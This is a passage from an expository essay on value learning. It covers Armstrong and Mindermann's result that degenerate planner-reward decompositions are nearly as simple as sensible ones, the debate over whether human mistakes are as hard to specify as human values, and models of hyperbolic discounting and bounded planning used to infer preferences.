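Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more weight, typically by halving a program's probability for every extra bit of length.

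They then construct three decompositions, which they call *degenerate*, that fit any policy π but that nobody would accept as an account of a person. The *indifferent planner*, p_π, from the first theorem, returns π for every reward function. The *greedy planner*, p_g, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it negates the reward function before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R), and −p_g always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

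| Planner and reward | What this implies about Carl | What a machine that maximised the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| p_π and 0 | He wants nothing at all, and just acts | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
| p_g and R_π | He wants to do exactly what he does, and never makes a mistake | Keep everything he does exactly as it is |
| −p_g and −R_π | He wants to do anything except what he does, and fails every time | Prevent whatever he would have done |

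All three reproduce Carl's behaviour perfectly. They are also very short, and the argument for this has three steps.

1. Any pair that fits Carl contains a recipe for his policy. Given a program for p and a program for R, a few more lines of code apply p to R, and the output is π. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the pair.
2. The policy is enough to build each degenerate pair. To get the indifferent planner, take a program for π and add an instruction to ignore the input; the zero reward costs almost nothing. To get R_π, add a line that checks whether an action matches π and returns 1 or 0. The greedy planner is a short loop that tries each action and keeps the best.
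3. Anyone who has a pair that fits can therefore extract the policy and rebuild it as a degenerate pair at a small extra cost.

Let K stand for Kolmogorov complexity, let a be the cost of wrapping the policy up and let b be the cost of applying a planner to a reward function. For the indifferent planner,

$$K(p_\pi, 0)\;\le\;K(\pi) + a\;\le\;K(p,R) + a + b$$

and this holds for every pair (p, R) that fits, however sensible or absurd it is. Suppose that the most insightful account of Carl takes a million bits and that a and b together come to 200. The account on which he wants nothing then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. No decomposition, however insightful, can be shorter than the degenerate ones by more than this small margin.

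An account that explains nothing can be this short because it doesn't have to list Carl's actions one by one. It can generate them by whatever method is most compact, which may be the sensible explanation itself, and then add the claim that he wants nothing.

### Choosing the programming language

Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the correct pair of human values and mistakes is the single character "0" and every other pair takes billions of characters. Translating between any two languages adds only a fixed number of characters, but that number can be arbitrarily large. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

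Armstrong and Mindermann avoid having to answer it in general. They list the operations that the proof uses, such as applying a planner to a reward function or flipping two signs, and measure how much these can lengthen a description in a given language. If the increase is never more than c bits, they call the language *c-reasonable*. In any c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. The rigged language fails this test because turning the favoured pair into a degenerate one lengthens the description enormously, even though the change takes only a loop and a comparison.

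This requirement seems fair, and ordinary programming languages should meet it with a small c. But the paper gives no number for c, only describing it as a value "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

Another possible solution is to penalise programs for running slowly as well as for being long. This seems to count against the greedy pair. The greedy planner has to score every action to find the best one, and R_π runs Carl's whole policy again for each score. With ten dishes on the menu, the pair simulates Carl ten times, though one simulation would reveal his choice.

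In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count running time, one that adds the time to the length of the program and one that adds the logarithm of the time. The indifferent pair is unaffected, because it ignores the reward function and runs the policy once. The other two are also unaffected if a planner may read the reward function's source code as well as its outputs. A few extra lines let the greedy planner recognise code of the form "run this policy and check for a match", extract the policy and run it once. The proof is only a sketch, and two of the three pairs need access to the source code, but one degenerate pair is enough to cause trouble.

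Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't work either, because a reward of zero is as simple as a reward can be. Limiting only the planner's complexity also fails, because the greedy planner is a short loop. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use a simple rule to divide the situations a person faces into two groups, then use the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other, splitting the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. They add that most such proposals they had heard came from a wish to escape the theorem, not from a principled view of what planners and rewards are.

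### Is the sensible account also simple?

The proof shows that absurd accounts of Carl are nearly as short as any account can be, but not that the sensible account is longer. If every extra bit halves an account's probability, 200 extra bits divide it by about 10⁶⁰. So if the sensible account were the shortest and the absurd ones were 200 bits longer, a simplicity prior would give the sensible account nearly all the probability. Showing that two accounts are within c bits of each other therefore isn't enough to show that the prior gives them similar probabilities.

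Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim. They conjecture that, in a reasonable language, a decomposition that agrees with human judgements about rationality is not close to being the simplest. As evidence, they note that these judgements are intricate and vary from person to person, and that there is a long history of failed attempts to find a simple rule. They don't prove the conjecture, and they explain that a proof is difficult because anyone who could formally define "reasonable" would probably have solved the original problem already.

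The draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper that went to reviewers tried to be more exact by assuming that describing the person's biases would take more than 5C bits beyond those needed to describe the policy, where C is a constant that depends on the language. The reviewer who had raised the question of credit thought the 5 had been chosen to make the proof work, and noted that nothing limited the size of C, even though the number of pairs counted as "among the simplest" grew exponentially with it. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Calling the claim a conjecture still seems more honest, because readers can then see that it is uncertain.

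Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, raised a different objection to the conjecture. He thought if the argument worked, it would prove far too much, because one could make the same argument about physics.

Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into initial conditions, C, and laws, L, that turn those conditions into the whole sequence of events, E, so that L(C) = E. This split also allows degenerate pairs. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the law could be "and then E happens", or the initial conditions could be E itself and the law could do nothing. One can build both pairs from E with little extra code, just as one can build the indifferent planner from Carl's policy. The real laws of physics are also complicated, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. Yet few people conclude that a preference for simplicity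 is useless in physics.

Kokotajlo accepted that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as anything else that fits, but denied that this counts against the sensible pair. He suggested that the shortest way to write down Carl's policy might be to write down what Carl wants and how he goes about getting it. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra code, and a search that started with the shortest programs would reach the sensible pair first. He did not believe this himself, but he argued that the evidence in the paper was compatible with it, because even if the sensible pair is very complex, everything else that reproduces a human's behaviour may be very complex too.

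He also gave an example in which people do seem to infer motives by simplicity. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives ineffectively and makes sure that others notice. An observer could conclude that he does care and add a separate excuse for each lapse, or conclude that he wants people to think he cares. The second explanation is much shorter, and many people would accept it for that reason.

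Kokotajlo was right that the proof leaves this possibility open. The comparison with physics is less convincing, for two reasons raised in the discussion that followed.

Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, and that the equivalent task here is predicting the policy, which everyone agrees is possible. With unlimited data and computing power, a physicist would be finished, but a machine with the same resources could predict Carl's behaviour perfectly and still have to decide what to bring him for lunch. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the same distinction with reference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He described how people treat a thing as a rational agent in order to predict it, whereas someone looking for a person's preferences wants to satisfy them.

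Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what *would have* happened, and that this depends on how they split laws from initial conditions. Suppose someone asks whether publishing the nuclear launch codes would have led to a launch. If the law is "E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, which implies that publishing the codes would not have led to a launch.

But another participant pointed out that physicists have evidence that is missing in Carl's case. They see the same laws at work from many different starting points. Every dropped ball is a new test of gravity, and a law that left out where each ball started would need a separate clause for every ball. A planner turns reward functions into behaviour, and Carl's planner has only ever worked on one reward function, his own. So nothing in his behaviour counts against a planner that would produce the same behaviour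 whatever the reward function.

Armstrong also tried to show directly that the sensible account must be longer. Besides the policy, it determines how far Carl falls short of his own aims in every situation he might face, a large table of his biases. The degenerate pairs determine only trivial tables, with no shortfall anywhere for two of them and the same shortfall at every step for the third. Armstrong compared this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks to two pictures that are at least partly unrelated has to be larger than a file that unpacks to only one of them.

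Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If the shortest program for Carl's policy already works out his actions from his wants and biases, then the second picture adds no complexity to the first. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said that someone would have to show a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, and nobody had.

The disagreement depends on how human beings work. If Carl's brain stores something like a reward function and uses it when he chooses, the shortest description of his behaviour may well include it. One critic said he would be astonished if it did. Kokotajlo's view was similar. He expected the shortest description to have many parts, and thought people would then argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should try to outdo. This makes the conjecture plausible, although the support comes from a guess about the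 brain rather than from the proof.

### The same person with the opposite values

One result doesn't depend on the conjecture at all. Take any pair (p, R) that fits Carl and put a minus sign in front of both halves. By the definition of a negative planner,

$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the new pair fits him exactly as well. The two signs cost almost nothing to write, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in a c-reasonable language the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits. The proof covers the sensible pair like any other. Even if a search for simple programs did arrive at a good account of Carl, there would be another account close beside it on which he wants precisely the reverse.

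In the canteen, the tempted Carl chooses as though he adds the true difference, −0.61, to a temptation of 2, which gives 1.39. His opposite truly prefers doughnuts by 0.61 but reverses that preference before he acts, so he subtracts 0.61 from the same temptation and also gets 1.39. One program has a plus sign where the other has a minus sign, and it's hard to see why either is simpler.

Kokotajlo thought that this, too, proved too much, since one can take any theory and reverse its parts so that the changes cancel out. Physicists could, for example, call the charge of the electron positive, change the signs in their equations to match, and predict every experiment as well as before. They lose nothing by being unable to say which version is true, because nobody acts on the sign. But a machine that serves Carl acts on the sign it assigns to his values. If it picks the wrong version, it will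 do all it can to give him what he least wants, and regret will reach its maximum.

Choosing between the two versions takes one extra piece of information, such as the assumption that people usually do better by their own values than they would by acting at random. This assumption seems fairly safe, but Anna violates it whenever she drives to work in a hurry. Armstrong estimated that two bits would be enough to exclude all the standard degenerate pairs. He expected other pairs, almost as absurd, to take their place. Excluding those would require more information, and so on until the person supplying it had written out the sensible account by hand.

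## What it means to say that mistakes are as hard to specify as values

The slogan that human mistakes are as hard to specify as human values leaves unclear how either was measured, and it blurs at least three comparisons. Christiano compared a model of mistakes with a model of behaviour. A second comparison, closer to the slogan's wording, is between mistakes and the values themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann asked how much someone would still have to specify after learning everything a person does. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

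### Mistakes compared with behaviour

Christiano's hunch is that human imperfections are no easier to model than human behaviour as a whole. His essay gives little argument for this, but he offered a reason in the comments on another essay, *Concept Safety*, in reply to Jacob Cannell, who was more optimistic. People often make mistakes because they run out of time to think. To predict which considerations someone won't reach, a model has to represent how she thinks about the ones she does reach. Christiano suspected that the "noise" in such a model would end up exactly as complex as the brain.

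Kolmogorov complexity gives some support to this, because a planner and a reward function that fit Anna can't together be much shorter than her policy:

$$K(p) + K(R) + b \;\ge\; K(\pi)$$

As before, b is the small number of bits needed to apply a planner to a reward function. If Anna's behaviour takes a million bits to describe and her values take ten thousand, an exact planner takes at least 990,000 bits, less b. Part of the appeal of IRL was that a reward function is much shorter than a policy. But the shorter the reward function, the more of the policy's complexity an exact planner must contain.

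This claim is less discouraging than it sounds. If modeling human error were only as hard as predicting human behavior, which Christiano expected AI to do well anyway, someone would eventually build an error model.

### Mistakes compared with values

It is hard to find anyone who says outright that an error model is as hard to write down as a full reward function. Two sources describe mistakes as hard to specify, but neither compares them with values. In a 2020 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Shah called it "kind of rough" to specify all the human biases. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, from the series he edited, says that people are complicated enough that any mistake model written by hand would be wrong.

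The closest thing to a direct statement is in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, which works through a simplified case of *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. A shopper values a cordless keyboard at $25, plus or minus random noise with a standard deviation of $5. If someone first asks for the last two digits of her social security number, s, her price moves a quarter of the way towards them:

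$$\text{price} = \tfrac{3}{4}\times 25 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,s + \text{noise}$$

Noise alone can't explain this over many trials. Two-digit numbers average about 50, so her average price is about $31.25. If her prices only varied randomly around $25, the average of 25 trials would seldom be more than $2 away from $25.

Two accounts remain possible. Either she values the keyboard at $25 and the number distorts her judgement, or her judgement is fine apart from the noise and she really does value a keyboard more after thinking of a bigger number. The first account puts a formula in the planner and the second puts the same formula in the reward function, so they are about the same length. The post concludes that "models with structured noise are no simpler than models with complex preferences". A modeller could break the tie by deciding in advance whether the planner or the reward function should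 be simple, but the post notes that people do have genuinely complex preferences, in cooking and music for example.

The keyboard example supports a narrower claim than "mistakes are as hard to specify as values". The formula is equally hard to specify whether the modeller assigns it to the shopper's values or to her bias. But in the account most people would accept, her values are a single number and the rest is her bias, so her mistakes are harder to specify than her values.

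### What behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is about how much complexity a sensible planner and reward function together add to a known policy. It leaves open which of the two adds more.

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's objection, Armstrong gave an example of the information he thought was missing. A sensible account has to include the fact that anchoring is a bias and that paying more for better-tasting chocolate isn't. The two look alike in a record of what someone does, because in both cases something about the situation changes and the price she will pay goes up.

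The right measure here is *conditional* complexity, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Christiano compared K(p) with K(π), but the conjecture concerns K(p,R|π). The difference is large, because a planner that needs a very long program on its own may need only a very short one given the behaviour π.

### Ten choices

Suppose Carl makes ten choices in a day, each between an option A and an option B.

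| Choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Carl does | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | A |
| What is best by his own values | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Mistake? | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Suppose a machine has watched Carl make ten choices in a day, each between A and B. To serve him well, it also needs information about which options were best by his own values. A friend of Carl's could list the ten right answers, which takes ten bits, or mark each of his choices as a mistake or not, which also takes ten bits. With the second list, the machine would copy the choices that weren't mistakes and reverse the ones that were. The machine can use its record of Carl's choices to convert either list into the other, so specifying his mistakes takes as much information as specifying his values.

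(With a longer menu, flagging a mistake wouldn't be enough. It would rule out the dish that Carl took, and the friend would still have to name the one that he should have taken.)

She can save effort if the mistakes are rare or follow a pattern. Suppose Carl made a thousand such choices and got exactly ten wrong. Identifying those ten takes about 78 bits, whereas giving all the right answers to a machine with no record of his choices would take a thousand. But if the machine already has a record of his choices, giving it the right answers also takes only about 78 bits, because most of them match what he did.

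Or suppose the mistakes in the table are exactly the choices Carl makes when he is hungry. The friend can then replace the whole list with the rule "reverse any choice Carl makes when he is hungry." This rule is a short theory of Carl's errors, and it also gives all ten right answers.

### The general argument

Nobody seems to have written out an argument that mistakes are, in general, as hard to specify as values. The following reconstruction uses Armstrong and Mindermann's tools.

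Round reward functions to a fixed number of decimal places, so that there are finitely many of them, and count rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant as one. Let N be the number of reward functions for which the planner p produces the observed policy π. Then

$$K(R\mid\pi)\;\le\;K(p\mid\pi) + \log_2 N + c$$

where c is a small constant. To see why, imagine a program that has π and needs to find R.

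1. It generates the planner p, at a cost of K(p|π) bits.
2. It runs p on every reward function in turn and keeps the N that produce π.
3. It picks out the right one by its place on that list, which takes log₂N bits.

Suppose a planner p narrows Carl's possible values to sixteen candidates, including his true values. Picking out the true ones then takes four bits. If his true values take 1,000 bits to specify beyond his behaviour, specifying p must take at least 996 − c bits. An error model informative enough to reveal Carl's values therefore takes nearly as many bits to specify as the values do.

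The words "informative enough" are essential. The planner that returns π for every reward function has a very short description given π, but it rules out no reward functions, so log₂N is enormous and the inequality barely constrains it. The Boltzmann planner has a short description and is informative, so the inequality implies that the reward function it selects has a short description given Carl's behaviour. This is true, since the modeller calculates that reward function from Carl's choice frequencies, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it represents what Carl wants.

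The argument also runs the other way, though with a different meaning of "error model". Someone who knows Carl's reward function and his environment can compute the best action in every situation. The result is a *correction map*, which gives the action that he should have taken by his own values. The instructions for computing it are short, so the map costs at most a little more than the values. (Running the computation could take longer than the age of the universe, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores.)

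The map may also be easier to specify than the values, because it covers only one environment. We can know that Anna should take the motorway without knowing whether she should take a tunnel that the council hasn't built yet.

A full planner contains far more information than a correction map because it specifies what Carl would do under other reward functions as well as his own. In the ten-choice example, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of right answers, and a planner assigns ten actions to each. An arbitrary table of this kind takes 10,240 bits. Carl has only ever acted on his own values, so his behaviour fills in at most one row. The other 1,023 rows describe how people with his failings but different values would act, and a machine designed to help Carl doesn't need them.

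So for a planner that leaves few reward functions open, and ignoring small constants,

$$K(\text{correction map}\mid\pi)\;\le\;K(R\mid\pi)\;\le\;K(p\mid\pi)$$

Specifying mistakes is at most as hard as specifying values if "mistakes" means the correction map, and at least as hard if it means the full planner. When Carl chooses between two options at a time in one fixed environment, the correction map contains the same information as the values relevant to that environment.

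### Relocation and difficulty

These inequalities show that IRL replaces the problem of specifying values with the problem of specifying mistakes, but they don't show how hard either problem is. They also hold if both are easy to specify. Suppose psychologists discovered a complete theory of human error that took 500 bits to write down and narrowed any person's reward function to sixteen candidates. Given Carl's behaviour, specifying his values would then take at most 504 bits plus c. The equivalence would still hold, and it would be good news, because solving one problem would solve the other.

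Replacing the problem of specifying values with the problem of specifying mistakes can also be useful. It may be easier to study when Carl goes wrong than what he wants, and a cause of mistakes such as hunger is easier to detect than what makes a life good. To argue that the replacement gains nothing, one must also assume that no short theory can describe human error.

The *complexity-of-value thesis*, the view that no short formula captures what people value, is not enough to establish this premise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite authors from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who have argued for the thesis, including Marvin Minsky, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But the thesis is about K(R), the complexity of the values themselves, while the argument requires K(R|π), their complexity once the behaviour is known, to be large. K(R) can be large even when K(R|π) is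 small. If a person made a thousand unrelated choices and got every one right, her values would be complex, at a thousand bits, but a machine that copied her would need no correction.

### Is there a short theory of human error?

The simplest theory of human mistakes is that people never make them. Economists call this approach *revealed preference* because it infers what people want directly from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is often an acceptable approximation, but they point out that someone who fails at an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Philosophers have proposed other methods, such as John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements until they agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think all of these methods remain underdefined and disputed.

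More promising candidates come from cognitive science. *Noise in Cognition* (2024) proposes that the brain approximates probabilistic inference by a local sampling algorithm, which uses randomness to move from one hypothesis to others nearby. The paper argues that this one procedure explains the rich structure of the variability in people's behaviour. (Another candidate, resource rationality, treats many apparent biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time.)

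If something like this is right, the description of the planner could be much shorter than a catalogue of biases would suggest. But we could have a theory of how people come to act as they do and still not know which actions were mistakes. *Noise in Cognition* even treats the randomness as central to human intelligence, in which case a machine couldn't simply remove it as error.

Other findings suggest that any compact theory of mistakes would have to account for circumstances. *Hybrid model reveals people act less rationally in complex games* discusses a study that trained machine learning models to predict how people play strategic games. The researchers found that how people reason about one another's actions depends heavily on context, especially the game's complexity. This rules out a fixed level of rationality for each person, although a single rule relating complexity to error might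 still be short.

Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence against a short theory begins with anchoring. The social security experiment, which Dan Ariely and colleagues ran with real products, seems to have found a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effects differed, why the percentages came out as they did, which people are most susceptible, and whether anyone could measure the bias in one person instead of a sample. An account of Carl's mistakes has to answer these questions for every bias he has, so it must contain a lot of numerical information.

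This is good evidence that an exact planner is complex. It is much weaker evidence about what behaviour leaves out, because a complete record of Carl's behaviour already contains the numbers needed to calculate his bias. Christiano's lookup table has a row for what Carl would pay for a bottle of wine after thinking of the number 80, and another for what he would pay if nobody had mentioned a number. If we add the one-sentence premise that the number should make no difference, we can subtract one price from the other to get the size of the bias for every product in the shop.

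It is hard to word the premise so that it covers the right cases. Carl may learn something about a wine's quality from its price tag, but not from his social security number. A rule telling him to ignore irrelevant influences would work only if someone had already explained which influences are irrelevant, in shops and everywhere else, and that explanation might be very long.

Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that they need to show what a sensible account adds to the behaviour, and they draw their evidence from how human judgements of rationality vary. The clearest case is the Allais paradox. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain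 $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second.

Let u(x) be the value of prize x, where winning nothing has value 0. For someone who maximises expected value, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the reverse. No way of valuing the prizes fits both choices. Either the person has made a mistake, or she cares about something besides the prizes, such as the misery of having turned down a sure million. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. Some participants changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

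Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians also differed systematically in how they explained the same behaviour, though two people can explain an outburst differently and still agree that it was a mistake. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found that people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. That makes it harder to settle the matter by asking Carl, because his answer would depend partly on the questions that came before it.

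All this makes it hard to believe that behaviour alone determines a single sensible account of a person's mistakes. It is less clear how many bits it would take to choose one. If there were a thousand rival codes of rationality, each short, ten bits would be enough to pick one out. The number of bits would be large only if people's disagreements were mostly independent, so that knowing someone's verdict on the Allais choices would barely help predict her verdict on procrastination, and each new question would need its own answer. Armstrong and Mindermann list the kinds of disagreement but don't estimate how well one predicts another.

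Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and people have *bias blind spots*, which hide their own biases from them. These facts show that intuition is a poor guide to human biases. They are weak evidence about how long a description of those biases must be, since people threw stones accurately for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the short law that describes a stone's flight.

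Armstrong and Mindermann also explain why the problem feels simpler than it is. They cite *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that things people do without effort can be extremely hard to program. For example, most people can see at once that a man who walks into a glass door didn't mean to. Armstrong later explained this through *theory of mind*, the human ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. Splitting behaviour into wishes and errors is complex for anything without this ability, but people have it and can't easily switch it off, so the split always feels simple to them.

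The length of a theory of error seems to depend on who will read it. A friend may only need to hear that "Carl overeats when he is tired." A program that has only a record of Carl's movements would also need a definition of overeating.

### Long descriptions can be easy to learn

One could object that description length is a poor measure of difficulty. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face, and a program that does it well may contain millions of numbers, but programs learn those numbers from photographs. If human error is merely complicated, a machine might learn it the same way.

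Cannell took roughly this view in his exchange with Christiano. He thought that a few hundred lines of code might be enough to describe the general form of a human-like agent, and that a very large amount of data about human behaviour would determine nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the resulting model would predict people well. But he saw no reason why the part labelled "utility function" would represent what people value, since training would reward accurate predictions regardless of which parts of the model produced them. Cannell then wrote out a simple version in four lines of mathematics, and conceded that it could set the reward to 1 everywhere and put everything else into its model of the world. He still expected a longer specification to succeed.

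The obstacle in that exchange was missing feedback, not complexity. Faces are complex too, but a program can learn to recognise them from photographs because the photographs come with names, and it gets a worse score when it confuses two people. A program that mistakes Carl's temptation for his taste predicts his lunches just as well as one that doesn't, so nothing in the data corrects it.

A short error model can also be hard to discover, and a longer one easy. If Anna is in a hurry, her error model is short, because she only has the journey times backwards, but no amount of watching her drive to work would reveal it. Carl's ten mistakes would take only ten questions to discover, even if they followed no pattern, provided that he knew the answers and told the truth.

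## Writing known biases into the model

Psychologists have spent decades describing particular ways in which people go wrong, so a modeller doesn't have to discover human error from scratch. If she suspects that someone has a certain bias, she can put it into the likelihood as a formula with an adjustable strength, k, and infer that strength together with the reward function:

$$P(R,k \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\,P(k)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R, k)$$

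Each value of k gives a different planner. At k = 0 there is no bias, so the modeller may also find that the person never had it. To learn what the person wants, she adds up the probability of each reward function over all values of k. She still has to assume what kind of error the person makes, but she can estimate its size from the data.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The standard example is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. The present value of a reward R that arrives after D days is

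$$V = \frac{R}{1 + kD}$$

Someone with k = 0.2 who can have 100 now or 110 tomorrow values tomorrow's money at 110/1.2, or 91.7, so she takes the 100. If the choice is between 100 in thirty days and 110 in thirty-one, she values them at 14.3 and 15.3, so she prefers the 110. Her preference switches to the 100 five days before the first payment, when both are worth 50 to her. The exponential discounting in a standard Markov decision process can't produce this reversal, because every extra day shrinks a reward by the same factor.

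Her behavior depends heavily on whether she foresees the reversal. A *naive* discounter plans as though she will weigh things later the way she does now, while a *sophisticated* one predicts her change of mind and plans around it.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built both types into the restaurant experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann later used as an example. A simulated walker is looking for lunch. The direct route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, and another branch of the same chain is slightly closer to where she starts.

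Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut is worth 6, with k = 1 and delays in minutes. The café is 12 minutes away, the doughnut shop on the route is 10 minutes away, and the closer branch is 8 minutes away. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 10/13, or 0.77, and a doughnut from the closer branch has a discounted value of 6/9, or 0.67, so a naive walker sets off for the café. Ten minutes later she is outside the doughnut shop. The café is still two minutes away, so its discounted value is 10/3, or 3.33, while a doughnut is worth the full 6, and she eats the doughnut.

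A sophisticated walker knows this would happen. If there is a 13-minute detour that avoids the shop, she takes it, because the café's value is then 10/14, or about 0.71, which is still higher than the closer branch's. If the detour took 15 minutes, she would go to the closer branch instead.

In the formal model, the two types differ in a single term. The expected utility of an action that lies d steps in the future is

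$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where a′ is the action she expects to take next. The naive walker predicts a′ by applying the discount for delay d + 1, while the sophisticated walker predicts it with a delay of zero, which is how she will actually choose when she gets there.

An observer sees someone walk towards the café and then eat at the doughnut shop beside it. No consistent preference explains this, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the closer branch and someone who preferred the café would have kept walking. A model without the bias can only treat this as noise. If the observer models the walker as a naive discounter, she can learn something about both the walker's tastes and the discount rate k. Ignoring noise, the café must be worth more than (1 + 12k)/(1 + 8k) times as much as a doughnut, or the walker wouldn't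 have set out for it, and less than 1 + 2k times as much, or the walker wouldn't have given in. With k = 1, the ratio is between 1.44 and 3. With k = 0.1, the lower limit is 1.22 and the upper limit is 1.20, so no ratio works and the observer can rule out that value of k.

### Comparing the inferences with people's

The full model had five unknowns: the utilities, the walker's beliefs about which places were open, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k, and the amount of random noise. In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café once, by the long way round. A model without the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts, but the model with it gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café.

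Evans and colleagues then showed the walks to people. In one experiment, 120 subjects who had already seen the walker go to the café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations in terms of yielding to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 subjects without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common explanations were also the three that scored highest in the model. Finally, 50 subjects saw the two doughnut trips and the one café trip, and 54 percent said the walker preferred the café.

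The closeness of 54 and 59 doesn't mean much, because 54 is a share of people and 59 is a degree of confidence. With a margin of error of 7 points, the subjects may also have been evenly split, and some of them may have assumed that people generally regret doughnuts. Still, the subjects, like the model, didn't simply take the more frequent choice to be the preferred one.

Evans and colleagues couldn't check whether either was right, because a walker in a diagram has no real preferences. They used human judgement as the standard and said that finding an alternative was a priority for later work.

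The formula also contains a value judgement. The model reports the walker's *undiscounted* utilities as her preferences, so it counts all of her discounting as error. Someone could reply that she wanted the doughnut when she bought it and that the plan she made twelve minutes from the café was the mistake. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the discount rate in IRL is a free parameter, and that even a rate fitted to someone's behaviour may be a product of the method and not a value that person holds. It suggests that an artificial adviser could usefully correct such inconsistencies. That may well be right, but the adviser would first need to know whether to follow the walker's earlier plan or her later desire for the doughnut.

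### Procrastinators and short-sighted diners

The bias can hide a strong preference almost completely. Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman with nine days to write a paper. The work has a utility of −1 whenever she does it, and delay reduces the reward only slightly. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. But with k = 1, the work seems to have a utility of only −0.5 if she plans it for tomorrow, so a naive discounter keeps putting it off until the last day.

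After six days, a program that assumes optimal behaviour plus noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the program's estimate of how much she values it returns to roughly where it started, because the program can fit the whole sequence only by treating her behaviour as extremely random. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

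Evans and his co-authors extended the method in a second paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). According to Kumar's summary in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), the paper added agents who plan by running rough simulations and two kinds of greedy or short-sighted agent. It reported that one concise model could represent all of these limits, and that a program that assumes optimality can make arbitrarily large mistakes about such agents in simple everyday situations.

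A choice between restaurants shows how the mistakes get so large. Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, plotted how much an observer thinks a diner likes restaurant A as the diner keeps choosing it, both with and without allowing for short-sightedness. Suppose there is an untried restaurant, B, with a 10 percent chance of being worth 10 a meal and otherwise worth nothing. With 101 meals ahead of her, a far-sighted diner should try B once, since a lucky discovery would pay off a hundred times. Refusing makes sense only if A is worth a and

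$$a \;\ge\; 1 + 0.1 \times 100 \times (10 - a)$$

which requires a to be at least 9.2. A diner who thinks only about tonight will refuse whenever A is worth more than 1, the average value of a first visit to B. An observer who assumes foresight will therefore conclude that A is superb when it may be barely edible, and the possible error grows with the size of the prize she passed up.

### Working out goals from failed plans

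People also fail because planning is hard. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues tried to infer goals from such failures. In one of their games, a player moves through a maze towards one of three gems, and each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem may use her only key on a door that brings her closer to it, then find a second locked door behind the first.

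Their model attributes the player's mistakes to limited search. She explores possible moves until a *search budget* runs out, heads for the most promising position she has found, and then plans again from there. The budget is a random number of positions, drawn by counting the successes before the second failure in repeated trials with success probability q = 0.95, and it averages 38. To infer her goal, the program runs many simulated players with different goals and budgets alongside her, and keeps those whose moves match hers.

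Eight people watched ten recordings of the game, six of which showed clumsy or failed plans, and guessed the player's goal as she played. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the program's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. When the player turned back for a key she had missed, both the people and the program revised their guesses. The Boltzmann model was slower to do so because it assumes that players are fairly likely to undo a move by accident.

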